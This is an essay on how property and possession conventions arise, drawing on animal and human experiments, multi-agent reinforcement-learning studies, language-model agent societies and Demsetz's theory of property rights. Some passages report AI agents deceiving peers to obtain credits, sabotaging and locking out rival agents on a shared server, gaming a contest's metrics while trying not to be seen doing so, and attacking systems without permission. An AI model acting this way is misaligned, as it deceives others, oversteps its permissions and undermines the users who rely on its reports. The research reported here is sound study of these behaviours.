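Laboratory experiments can test respect for possession more directly. In *Possession is nine tenths of the law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti had 474 people, mostly students, play Hawk-Dove for 50 tokens in groups of six. Each person played 30 rounds with partners drawn at random from the group. If both fought, each lost 25 tokens on average. The researchers never mentioned property or possession in the instructions. The treatments differed in how one player in each pair got a special role.

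| Treatment | What decided the role | What the player with the role received |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | A one-minute contest at positioning sliders on a screen | The 50 tokens |
| Treasure Trove | A race to find and enter a hidden code | The 50 tokens |
| Gift | Chance | The 50 tokens |
| Master Red | A race to find and enter a hidden code | A colour label |
| Lucky Red | Chance | A colour label |

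In the two colour treatments, nobody had the tokens before the game began. Any of these roles could in theory have settled the contest, but in Lucky Red only one of the 15 groups settled on a clear rule. In the other four treatments, players with the role tended to fight and their partners tended to give way. Players with the role fought most often in Labor, followed by Treasure Trove, Master Red, Gift and Lucky Red.

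Possession and earning it both mattered. Players coordinated on "the holder fights, the other yields" most often in Labor, and the rates in Treasure Trove and Master Red weren't significantly different. The rate in Gift was somewhat lower. So people who had won a race but held nothing coordinated better than people who held tokens by luck. Participants may have considered who deserved the tokens as much as who had them.

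The students had also grown up with property law, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate instinct from upbringing. Gintis describes observations at a day-care centre, where toddlers aged one to two tried to take things from each other 11.7 times an hour, and preschoolers about two years older 5.4 times. In both groups, a child was more likely to succeed in taking a toy if that child had been playing with it in the previous minute. But toddlers decided whether to resist mainly by who was dominant, while preschoolers took account of who had just had the toy. Children seem to claim their own possessions at a younger age than they respect other people's, which could reflect either learning or maturation.

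Whether people respect possession also depends on how resources are distributed. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had people control avatars that could gather food, worth real money, and fight over it. Whoever arrived first was more likely to win when the food was in patches. When it was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and no such rule appeared. This fits Hume's view that property is useful only when things are scarce, and it suggests that people can adopt or drop the rule as circumstances change.

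### Most of what people acquire, they hand over

A rule about keeping what one has may still explain little of human ownership, because people usually pass on what they acquire, as Hartley (2019) argues in *The continuing evolution of ownership*. Among the Netsilik of the Arctic, twelve of the fourteen portions of a seal go to sharing partners from outside the hunter's close circle. Hartley calls this communal ownership and describes two other kinds. Under command ownership, goods go to people of higher status, as when chiefs on the Pacific coast of North America collected tribute. Under titled ownership, they go to whoever has a legal or contractual claim.

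Hartley's model has three strategies. Resisters get a resource from the environment at cost c and fight to keep it, Transferrers get it but give it up on demand, and Demanders only take from others. The resource is worth v, a fight costs each side f, and a Demander beats a Resister with probability P. First possession survives as long as

(1 − P)v > f + c

Suppose v is 10, c is 2, f is 3 and P is 0.4. A Resister facing a Demander can expect to keep 6 and spend 5, so resisting is worthwhile. If better weapons make fights more damaging and raise f to 5, resisting is no longer worthwhile. Transferrers can then persist alongside Demanders if handing things over brings them a benefit b greater than c, such as protection by the group or a share of other people's catches. If b is lower than c, Demanders take over, but only briefly, because nobody is producing anything for them to take.

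This limits how far the Hawk-Dove account extends but doesn't refute it, since the account concerns two parties who both want to keep the same thing. An employee who hands over a finished product isn't yielding to a stronger rival, and a landlord's claim to rent doesn't depend on who is living in the house. Hartley adds that modern property depends on a promise of future returns, so it may come under strain if resources become much scarcer.

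### Which of these causes could exist in software

An AI agent has no evolutionary history of defending nests, so there is no reason to assume it is attached to what it holds. It also resembles a Transferrer more than a sparrow, since its principal normally receives the results of its work. The principal would also receive the protection or payment that makes handing things over worthwhile in Hartley's model.

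Holders could easily win for other reasons, such as having unfinished work to lose or being more persistent. If some agents on the three firms' cluster retried failed jobs more than others did, they would end up holding most of the chips, as aggressive butterflies end up in the sunny patches. The operator would then see holders nearly always winning in the log, even if no agent respected possession. The operator could test for this as Davies did, by putting a different agent in the slot before letting the first one return.

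Agents could also learn a convention by trial and error, leaving occupied slots alone because past clashes lowered their rewards. A language-model agent might instead copy the habit, and perhaps the human preference for earned possessions, from human writing, which is full of owners, thieves and queues. The two kinds of agent could behave identically until interference carried little penalty. An agent still learning from its rewards would then have reason to start taking occupied slots, while one that had copied the human rule might continue to leave them alone.

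## Territory, theft and trade among artificial agents

Researchers have watched both kinds of agent compete for resources. The early experiments used reinforcement-learning agents, which start by acting at random and gradually favour actions that have earned a numerical reward. These agents start without any concept of owners, thieves or queues, so any property-like habit they develop must come from the rewards and the rules of the game.

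### Apples and a time-out beam

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues had twelve agents collect apples on a grid. An apple can regrow only if others remain nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of refilling if there are more than four apples within two squares, but only a 1% chance if there are one or two. Once the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent also has a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target can't collect apples while it is out of the game.

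An agent playing alone learned to leave enough apples for regrowth. Twelve agents playing together went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 games, they got better at finding apples and soon stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing. They then became so good at harvesting that, at the low point, they emptied the map about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had wandered at random.

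The harvest recovered from about game 1,500 because the agents learned that shooting rivals left more apples for themselves. They first did this when apples were scarce, and later even when there were plenty. With so many agents out of the game at any moment, the apples had time to regrow, and the total harvest ended slightly above its original level. In a version without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

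So the agents avoided ruining the orchard, but they did it by constantly knocking each other out, and none yielded to another's claim. Perolat and colleagues also found that, late in training, an agent did better using the beam than not using it, however many of the others used it, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not used it. Attacking is much less risky here than in the Hawk-Dove game, since an agent that shoots first loses only the time it takes to aim.

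Behavior that looked more like property appeared when only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and let the apples there regrow. The other eleven stripped the rest of the map. The agent with the beam collected more apples than they did while moving around less. Economists would expect this, because a sole user bears all the losses from overharvesting and keeps all the gains from restraint.

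But exclusion by force is different from mutual respect. The other agents couldn't fight back, so this territory is more like the dominant baboon taking food from a lower-ranking one than the coat on the cinema seat. One could test for respect by switching off the beam after training. Agents that had learned only to avoid getting shot would presumably return once they found it was safe. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) makes the same point about groups of language models, where identical cooperative behaviour can come from shared expectations, incentives or imitation.

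Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam again and changed the walls. On maps where each of four regions had a single entrance, an agent could guard a region alone, and harvests were more unequal than on maps with extra entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard its region took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer than the rest.

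An agent's share therefore depended partly on luck in learning and partly on the layout. The operator of a computing cluster also chooses its layout, and letting an agent reserve a whole block of chips with one command is like giving it a region with a single door.

### The trouble with going first

Holding territory only requires an agent to keep others out, but trade requires two agents to coordinate, which is surprisingly hard for reinforcement learners. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built a world called Fruit Market, in which some agents are better at producing apples and others at producing bananas. An agent can broadcast an offer, chosen from a fixed list, to exchange one fruit for the other. As soon as another agent accepts, the software swaps the goods in a single step.

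With this help, the agents learned to trade, and their prices mostly responded to changes in supply and demand as standard economics predicts. Some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

Johanson and colleagues also tried removing the automatic swap. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) reports that agents that could instead drop fruit and pick it up learned not to give anything away, and that exchange required the built-in swap.

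One cause is the difficulty of joint exploration. A reinforcement learner can strengthen a behavior only after performing it by chance, and the chance of performing a particular sequence of actions falls exponentially with its length. Suppose two agents each have nine possible actions, and an exchange takes three from each: put the food down, step across, and pick up what the other has left. If both act at random, the chance that they produce those six actions in order is 1 in 9⁶, or about one in 530,000. The automatic swap requires only one action from each. Johanson and colleagues add that the usual remedy, rewarding an agent for its own curiosity, suits this problem badly because one agent's curiosity is hard to coordinate with another's.

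The other cause is exposure to theft. If an agent puts down an apple in the hope of getting a banana, the other agent can take the apple and give nothing in return. This loss makes the first agent less likely to drop food again. The exploration problem then gets worse, because agents stop dropping food before others have learned to respond to it. The automatic swap removes this danger as well, since neither agent has to give up its own fruit before it gets the other's.

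The evolutionary model in which Yee's Traders displace other strategies omits this stage. Its Traders can sell from the start, and every sale succeeds.

### Bartering around a campfire

Garbus and Pollack got agents to trade without an automatic swap. In their Trading Game, four agents gather fruit on one side of a grid and greens on the other. At each step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of whatever it carries. It earns a reward of 1 for eating both foods or 0.1 for eating only one, plus a reward for gathering. A day is long enough to empty one patch. At night, an agent in the dark loses up to 10 per step, so all four do best to wait by a campfire in the middle of the map.

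After about 10,000 rounds of training, the agents had learned to gather food by day and return to the fire at night. For roughly the next 45,000 rounds, they sat by the fire and ate what they had brought. They began exchanging food around round 55,000, at first only half a unit over three nights. Thousands of rounds later, exchange levelled off at about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights, close to the practical maximum.

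In four of the five trials, the agents split into two pairs. Partners stood on neighbouring squares, each put down half a unit of food, then swapped places and picked up what the other had left. Half a unit lasts five steps and brings a total reward of 0.5 if eaten without the other food. Five steps with both foods bring 5, so an agent gains about 4.5 from an exchange and loses only 0.5 if its partner cheats.

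Despite these odds, the agents guarded their food closely. The researchers took control of one agent at a time and tried to grab its partner's food without leaving any in return, or to take back its own food once the partner had put some down. The partner recovered its food every time. The agents seem to have stood a square apart as a precaution, since the distance gave them time to take back their offers.

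The agents were less careful about outsiders. The researchers steered a third agent into the exchange and stole from seven of the eight pairs at least once. Some pairs stopped trading after a theft and others carried on as before. The researchers also kept the usual partners away from the fire to see whether agents would trade with someone new. Some of these new pairs exchanged nearly the normal amount, but many exchanged nothing. So the typical agent had learned how to deal with one particular partner rather than learning a general rule about whose food is whose.

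The fifth trial went differently. Two agents, blue and orange, shared a fruit patch, and a third, pink, had a patch of greens to itself. Each night pink dropped some greens away from blue. Orange went to collect them, and pink and blue traded undisturbed. When the researchers stopped pink from leaving the greens, orange got in the way of the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, a theory of food sharing among animals in which an owner lets others take food that isn't worth defending. Pink also resembles the Transferrers in Hartley's model, who hand things over because they get something in return. In this case, orange left pink alone.

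Exchange depended on long nights with a high penalty for being out in the dark. When the maximum penalty was 3 instead of 10, the agents stayed out after dark to gather both foods for themselves. They traded less, earned less in total, and spent so much longer in the dark that they lost more to the penalty. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they would never eat, but others rarely gave anything back, even after ten real days of training. Garbus and Pollack suggest that exchange failed in Fruit Market for a similar reason, because the agents there could wander off and didn't keep meeting the same partner.

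The partners also stuck to a custom when conditions changed. After the researchers made one food 50% more plentiful than the other, the agents still traded the two at close to one for one, whereas prices in Fruit Market had adjusted. Garbus and Pollack don't offer an explanation.

### A town with a tool for stealing

Language-model agents use a large language model to read and write text and call tools. Unlike agents that have to discover exchange by chance, they start with concepts of exchange and theft. Researchers now leave groups of them together for days at a time.

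In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) created a simulated town with more than 40 places and over 120 tools, and ran five copies of it for 15 days. Each copy had ten agents with jobs such as explorer or conflict mediator. Agents needed "compute credits" to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. Each agent started with three credits and could win more in contests decided by its peers' votes, or steal them from an agent standing nearby. The instructions explained the tool for stealing but described theft as illegal and risky, and the town's constitution banned it along with violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

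The five towns had the same rules and jobs, and differed only in the model behind the agents.

| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None; all died within four days | Rose quickly, mostly violence and arson | A few proposals before the collapse |
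| GPT-5-mini | None | Few | None |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, often close to deadlock |

These results come from one run per town, though Akkil and colleagues saw the same broad pattern in repeat runs. They chose cheaper models to save money and don't treat the results as a ranking.

In the mixed town, 24 of the 237 crimes were thefts. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 20 of them. A Claude agent, whose job description told it to take risks that others avoid, committed two, although the all-Claude town had no thefts. Two thefts are too few to support a conclusion, but Grok agents also behaved differently in the mixed town, where crimes made up 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it.

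The absence of theft among the Claude agents is more striking because nothing enforced the ban. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that an agent could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect. The evolutionary models don't predict such restraint when taking things carries no danger.

There are simpler explanations than respect for possession, though. The constitution, the agents' prompts and the theft tool's description all contained instructions not to steal. The agents may also have had little incentive to steal. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the town's logs that crime gained the criminal nothing of value, even though the theft tool was meant to transfer credits. They also concluded that the agents who died had run out of energy, so the Grok town's collapse is not evidence that theft destroys a society.

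The Claude agents also got credits by announcing that they had none left and would soon shut down, then asking several others for one credit each, even though the ledger showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The other agents gave up their credits voluntarily, so a rule against taking what others possess wouldn't have protected them.

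Rules can be enforced by blocking an action or by penalising it afterwards. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the two in a smaller town they built, with agents running on a Grok model. They had also designed the enforcement system they were testing. When the software blocked the tools for theft and other crimes, no crime took place. When it allowed them and penalised offenders after a proven report, the penalised agent usually offended again, with a median delay of one game hour. One agent, instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", committed most of the crimes, and most of them were intimidation, not theft.

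Refusing a theft unsurprisingly prevents it. The failure of the penalties is more informative, though it mostly concerns a single agent. The Hawk-Dove account of possession assumes that a damaging fight makes an agent less inclined to fight next time. This is more or less true by definition of a reinforcement learner that keeps training, but a language-model agent may keep following its instructions however much it loses.

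### Learning a rule nobody has written down

The town's rules explicitly banned theft, which is a familiar prohibition, but many conventions about resources are local and unwritten. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn such conventions from the behaviour of others.

Their newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café or a clothing shop, where five to nine other agents already follow a hidden norm. The researchers made the 50 norms arbitrary so that a model couldn't remember them from its training. Eleven concern how shared resources are allocated. They may limit how many agents can use something, reserve certain doors or seats for agents with a particular shirt colour, or fix the order in which agents may claim seats. The rest govern where agents may go, how they move and how they queue.

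Agents are physically able to break the norm, but one that does gets a red cross that everybody can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then has to complete new tasks without breaking it, using only what it believes at that point. Li and colleagues counted a test as a success if the newcomer finished both parts of the task and never broke the norm.

| Who was tested | Success, all norms | Success, allocation norms |
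|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% | 84.8% |
| Best human result for each norm (25 norms) | 88% | 67% |

The models had little trouble with the tasks themselves. Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm when told what it was, but discovering the norms was hard. Each allocation score rests on only 33 tests, so the gap between the two best models may not be meaningful, but allocation norms were also the hardest for people. To follow them, a newcomer may have to track what each agent already has and which group it belongs to.

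Models learned most from breaking the rule themselves. They learned less from seeing another agent get a red cross, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief even though other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without being penalized, and revised it only after getting a cross itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, either alone or in combination with learning from their own mistakes. After Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms, its success rate on norms it hadn't seen rose from zero to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from observing others.

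This weakness matters especially for possession, because agents respect possession mostly by not taking things. If a fourth firm's agent joined the three firms' cluster, its only evidence of the convention about chips 1 to 32 would be that the other agents stay off them. An agent that learns mainly from its own penalties would discover the rule by taking the chips and being penalized. If it had a large budget and many jobs, it could do a lot of damage before then.

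NormGym can't show whether models would create such a rule, because the other agents follow scripts and the software assigns the crosses. The test is also harder than real life in one respect, because its norms are meaningless by design. Models are trained on many stories about people who leave other people's things alone, so they might infer a rule about possession much faster than a rule about shirt colours.

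### Other agents' files and servers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to the situation on the cluster, because it describes Claude models working on the same code, queue and server.

In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files, made conflicting changes and abandoned much of the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together, with a typical agent keeping to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

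The agents that kept to their own files came closest in these experiments to a possession convention that nobody had asked for. They had been instructed to form teams and work with each other. The habit also makes sense in Hawk-Dove terms, since a clash over a file can waste both agents' work and an agent can always start another file. But Anthropic's measure of who wrote what can't show whether an agent stayed out of a file because it belonged to another agent or because it had no reason to open it. The agents also shared a goal, so they had less to gain by taking over one another's files than agents of rival firms would.

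No property-like convention developed among agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and each repeatedly submitted requests to get its own jobs in. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A place in a queue gives an agent no control over anything, so there is little to possess, and submitting an extra request takes almost no effort.

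Agents that run on the same model also tend to have the same idea at once. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. This could help a convention form, because identical agents will probably find the same rule obvious. But it hurts when nothing distinguishes the agents' positions, because they will all try to take the same thing. A difference in role, such as one agent already being there, would give them a reason to act differently.

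Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have incompatible tasks. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on the same server, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, some when the others gave up, and some in a truce. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all.

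Agents running on the more capable Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace with them, so greater ability didn't simply bring more peace. In many truces, the agents apologised in writing, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

Possession did not decide any of the settlements that Anthropic describes. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language made the program run best, and the losers handed over the code. One contestant looked for measures that would favour its own language while appearing neutral, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Hume objected to assigning goods to whoever they suit best for much the same reason, that the parties are biased judges. The contest still ended the fighting, so the objection isn't decisive. But the losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set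 them, and a firm whose agent conceded the use of a server this way might not consider it a peaceful settlement.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses cases outside such tests in which groups of agents attacked systems they had no permission to use.

### What the designers built in

In both environments where reinforcement learners came to trade, the software already protected what they held. Fruit Market moved goods only when both sides had agreed. The Trading Game has no action for taking food that another agent is carrying, so an agent risked only the half unit it had put on the ground. These agents learned to exchange goods and to guard them during the few seconds when they were exposed. They had no occasion to learn to leave alone what others held, because they couldn't take it.

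The apple gatherers had no such protection, since an apple belonged to nobody until an agent picked it. They learned to shoot each other instead of dividing the map into territories and leaving each other's alone, as people have done in laboratory versions of the game. Part of the reason may be that agents in Perolat and colleagues' game lost little by using the beam, and the target couldn't retaliate for 25 steps. Foley's learners did develop a convention about who gives way, but in their game a clash always hurt both sides. So trial and error can produce a rule of possession, or its reverse, if agents can take things but lose something by doing so.

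It is harder to tell what the designers built into language-model agents. A model may leave other agents' credits alone because its prompt forbids stealing, because its developer trained it to behave well, because it has absorbed human ideas about property, or because it expects bad consequences. The experiments so far can't separate these causes. Researchers could try to separate them by removing the ban from the prompt, or by varying how much a thief stands to gain and whether the victim can retaliate. They could also repeat Davies's butterfly test with agents.

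Asking the agents directly may also help. Muralidharan and colleagues had groups of language models play a game in which each decides how much to contribute to a common pot. After every round, they privately asked each agent what others typically gave and what an agent ought to give. By the end, the agents agreed more closely on what others gave than on what an agent ought to give. A similar question about possession could distinguish an agent that only expects others to defend their chips from one that thinks the chips belong to those others.

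Such answers need careful interpretation, because agents in all four model families contributed more when researchers asked about their expectations. A cluster operator might therefore get agents to respect a convention more reliably just by having them state it.

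## When exclusive rights are worth their cost

In most of these experiments, the designers decided in advance what agents could take and what the software would protect. On a real cluster, somebody has to define each right, record who holds it, enforce it, and pay for that work.

The best-known account of when exclusive rights are worth their cost is Harold Demsetz's *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). It starts from externalities, the effects on other people that someone ignores because it would cost too much to bring them into the decision. A hunter who traps a beaver leaves fewer for everyone else, but has little reason to hold back, because another hunter may trap any beaver left alive. A hunter who can keep others off the land bears that loss and so has a reason to avoid it. Demsetz argues that property rights develop when the gain from taking such effects into account becomes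 larger than the cost of doing so, usually because a new technology or market has changed what things are worth.

### Sixteen agents where eight would do

Suppose more firms rent space on the cluster, each with one agent. Their jobs share the same storage and network, so every extra job slows the others. If n agents run jobs at the same time, their results are worth 20n − n² in total, and each agent has running costs of 4. The surplus after costs is 16n − n².

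| Agents | Total output | Output per agent | Surplus after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 8 | 96 | 12 | 64 |
| 9 | 99 | 11 | 63 |
| 12 | 96 | 8 | 48 |
| 16 | 64 | 4 | 0 |

The best number is eight. A ninth agent adds only 3 to total output, which is less than its own cost of 4. It would still join, because it would get 11 and make a profit of 7. Most of what it gets comes at the expense of the other eight, whose output falls from 12 each to 11. Under open access, agents keep joining until each just covers its costs, which happens at sixteen. The surplus is then zero, and the sixteen agents together produce a third less than eight would.

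*The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977) uses the same reasoning, taken from the economist Steven Cheung, to describe miners crowding onto gold-bearing land.

Keeping the number at eight is worth 64, so exclusion is worthwhile only if defining and policing the rights costs less than 64. If it costs 100, the free-for-all is better. If the results then double in value, the best number of agents rises to nine, their surplus would be 162, and exclusion at a cost of 100 becomes worthwhile. Demsetz would expect rights to appear then. Umbeck objects that people also try harder to steal something valuable and argue harder over who should get it, so the cost of exclusion might have risen to 170. On his account, rising value leads to exclusive rights only if the cost of creating and enforcing them rises more slowly.

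### Beaver in Labrador

Demsetz's main evidence is the history of the Innu, whom the French called the Montagnais, and other peoples around Quebec and on the Labrador Peninsula. He relied on the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who found no sign of private hunting land in a Jesuit's record of a winter with the Innu in 1633–34, or in a short account from 1647–48. By the early 1700s, groups near Quebec were allotting hunting grounds temporarily. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to keep others off. By mid-century, the territories were fairly stable.

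In Demsetz's explanation, European demand made furs valuable, hunting increased, and each hunter's catch became a greater loss to the others. Forest animals also stay in a small area, so a family that spared some of its beaver could expect to find them there the next year. Some families divided their land into quarters, hunted a different quarter each year and kept a tract in the centre as a reserve. A family's right to its beaver mainly protected what the traders would buy, since a starving hunter could kill and eat someone else's beaver as long as they left the fur and tail. On the southwestern plains, the animals had less commercial value and wandered widely, and no comparable hunting territories developed.

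Later research has complicated this history. The ethnohistorian Toby Morantz, in *Foreword* (2018), reports that scholars now agree the family territories are "old". They are widespread among Algonquian peoples, and it makes sense for winter hunters to know their ground and avoid competing for it. If the territories existed before the fur trade, the trade can't have created them, though it may have made them stricter. Morantz's earliest explicit record of trespass, in a trading-post journal from 1745, is too late to settle whether the territories came first.

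The rights also look less like private ownership than Demsetz suggested. According to the research Morantz reviews, groups of several James Bay Cree households held rights to the animals more than to the land, under a leader who acted as a custodian. McManus (1972), in *An Economic Analysis of Indian Behavior in the North American Fur Trade*, notes that "owners" couldn't transfer their rights to take beaver, and that nobody seems to have tried to punish trespassers in the few recorded cases. This conflicts with an anthropologist's earlier report, which Demsetz cites, that families did retaliate.

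The theory holds up better for migratory caribou. Morantz found no sign in the traders' journals of family territories among the more northerly people who hunted them, as Demsetz would expect for animals that nobody can keep on their own land.

But a rise in value didn't reliably protect the beaver. *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade* (Carlos and Lewis, 1999) compares three Hudson's Bay Company trading posts. At Fort Churchill, the company was the only buyer, the prices it paid hunters hardly rose, and the beaver survived. At Fort Albany and York Factory, competition from French traders pushed prices up, and hunters depleted the stock. Carlos and Lewis consider the lack of well-defined Native property rights crucial to this outcome.

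In their history of the fur trade, Carlos and Lewis show that a beaver pelt sold for about 5 shillings in London between 1713 and 1722, and for an average of over 12 shillings between 1746 and 1763. Fort Albany took in nearly 23,000 pelts a year in 1748 and 1749 but only 3,600 in 1770. Their simulations suggest that after the 1730s the beaver population fell to about half the level that would have given the largest sustainable catch. The decline shows that a resource can more than double in price and be depleted before anyone manages to protect it. It doesn't refute Demsetz's account of Labrador, because the trading posts they studied were a long way from the hunting grounds he described.

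### A cheaper fence

Exclusion can also become worthwhile because it gets cheaper. In *The not so wild, wild west*, Anderson and Hill (2004) argue that ownership on the American frontier evolved as resources gained value or as rights became less costly to establish. In a 1975 article, they treated protecting property as an investment that people make as long as it pays, and barbed wire as an invention that made protection cheaper.

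*Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck 2010) tested the effect of barbed wire on the Plains, where farmers could have secure title to their land and still lose their crops to other people's cattle. In many places the law gave them no compensation unless they had put up a proper fence, and wood was scarce. In Iowa, wooden fencing cost $0.91 to $1.31 a rod (about five metres) in 1871. Barbed wire fencing cost $0.60 a rod in 1874 and less than $0.30 in 1885. The price of the wire itself fell from $20 per hundred pounds in 1874 to $1.80 in 1897, partly because manufacturers had developed cheap steel for unrelated reasons.

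Barbed wire made the most difference where wood was scarce, so Hornbeck compared counties with almost no woodland to counties that had enough wood for fences. Between 1880 and 1900, the share of farmland that farmers had improved rose 19 percentage points more in the counties with almost no woodland. Crop productivity also rose 23% more there between 1880 and 1890. All of this productivity gain was in crops that cattle could easily damage, and none was in hay. The resulting increase in land values came to about 0.9% of US national income.

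This is better evidence than the beaver history because it compares places that the same invention affected to different degrees. Cheap fencing also helped farmers control their own cattle, which could explain some of the gain. Hornbeck doubts that this was the main reason, since the counties that benefited most came to specialise in either crops or cattle instead of combining them.

However, the study is about making an existing right effective, not how people came to have one. Some states had tried to protect farmers by making cattle owners liable for damage, apparently with little effect. These laws were hard to enforce, so they were worth less to Plains farmers than fences were.

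### Claims in the gold fields

In California, people created exclusive rights with almost no government to help them. James Marshall found gold there on 24 January 1848. Less than three weeks later, the military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining land and put nothing in their place. He couldn't have enforced much anyway, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and were deserting for the mines.

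Umbeck found no agreement from 1848 that gave a miner exclusive rights to a piece of ground. By the end of that year there were 5,000 to 10,000 miners, but the known gold fields covered more than 10,000 square miles, so it was easier to move on than to fight. Some groups travelled together but let each man keep whatever he dug up. As soon as one of them made a rich find, the others rushed to the spot, and four or five men might end up digging in a circle six feet across. They also spied on each other, and the effort they put into spying and rushing produced no extra gold.

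Nearly 40,000 people arrived in San Francisco by boat in 1849, and good land became scarce. Miners then met and divided the ground into claims, from thirty feet square at Nevada City to a hundred feet square at Jackass Gulch. A miner usually had to work a claim to keep it. At Jackass Gulch, miners lost a claim if they left it for five days without a good excuse while there was water to work it. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements, all of which the miners had settled by majority vote. Congress offered miners full legal title in 1866, but only four claims had received it by the end of 1867, which suggests that most miners were content with the rights they had made for themselves.

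The timing fits Demsetz's theory well, since exclusive claims appeared within about a year of the land becoming crowded. But the economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright dispute how exclusive the claims were. They argue in *Order Without Law* (2005) that the miners' codes dealt as much with the rights of claim jumpers, people who took over someone else's claim, as with those of claim holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. They write in *Gold Rush Legacy* that claim jumping became the most common way to get a claim. They attribute this to the fact that a few deposits were extremely rich and most were nearly worthless, so a miner with a poor claim wanted to be free to take a better one.

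So the miners did create rights when the land became valuable, but Demsetz's theory doesn't explain why they chose rights that were so easy to lose.

### Who makes the rights, and for whom?

A more basic criticism of Demsetz's account is that it specifies no mechanism or political process that would create the rights. Kimbrough (2011), in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, reports that the economist Thráinn Eggertsson called it the "naïve theory" of property for this reason. Everyone on the crowded cluster could gain from a limit of eight agents if the eight that remained compensated the eight that left. But some agent would have to propose the limit, work out the compensation and provide the monitoring, and each would prefer that another did it.

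Demsetz had partly anticipated this. He wrote that rights need not be planned, and that a society might find them by trial and error, keeping the rules that work. Kimbrough also mentions later remarks in which Demsetz seems to have said that he wanted to explain why property evolves, not how. That is a fair defence, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any absence of rights can be explained by saying that they must have cost too much. The miners' meetings are a better answer, since they show who acted and how. They may have worked because the miners were all present and nearly all armed. A cluster, by contrast, has an operator who can simply impose a limit.

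People may also create exclusive rights for their own benefit. Suppose the sixteen agents already follow a loose rule that gives them a surplus of 50, or about 3 each. If one agent took over the cluster and admitted only eight jobs, all its own, at a cost of 40, it would make 64 − 40 = 24. That is far more than its earlier 3, but the total surplus would fall from 50 to 24. Hornbeck likewise notes that private decisions to enclose land can lead to more or less enclosure than is best for society. In one Californian camp, a group of men had staked out the whole riverbank, but newcomers outnumbered them and voted to cut every claim to forty feet.

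A defender of Demsetz could reply that the other fifteen agents stand to lose about 47, so they could pay the would-be owner 30 to leave things as they are, and everyone would be better off. An example from Demsetz's own argument shows why this might fail. A farmer offers to pay an engineer not to build a dam on communal land, and the engineer replies that he can't stop another engineer from building one. Similarly, once the fifteen had paid off one agent, another could make the same threat.

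A third criticism is that people can prevent overuse without dividing up the resource. Demsetz defined communal ownership as a right that every member of the community can exercise, and his example of overhunting assumes that nobody can limit how much anyone takes. But a community can exclude outsiders and restrict its own members, as lobstermen did in Maine. Kimbrough cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on groups that manage irrigation and grazing land this way. On the cluster, a limit of eight jobs at a time and a rota would produce the same surplus of 64, less the cost of policing, and all sixteen agents would get a share.

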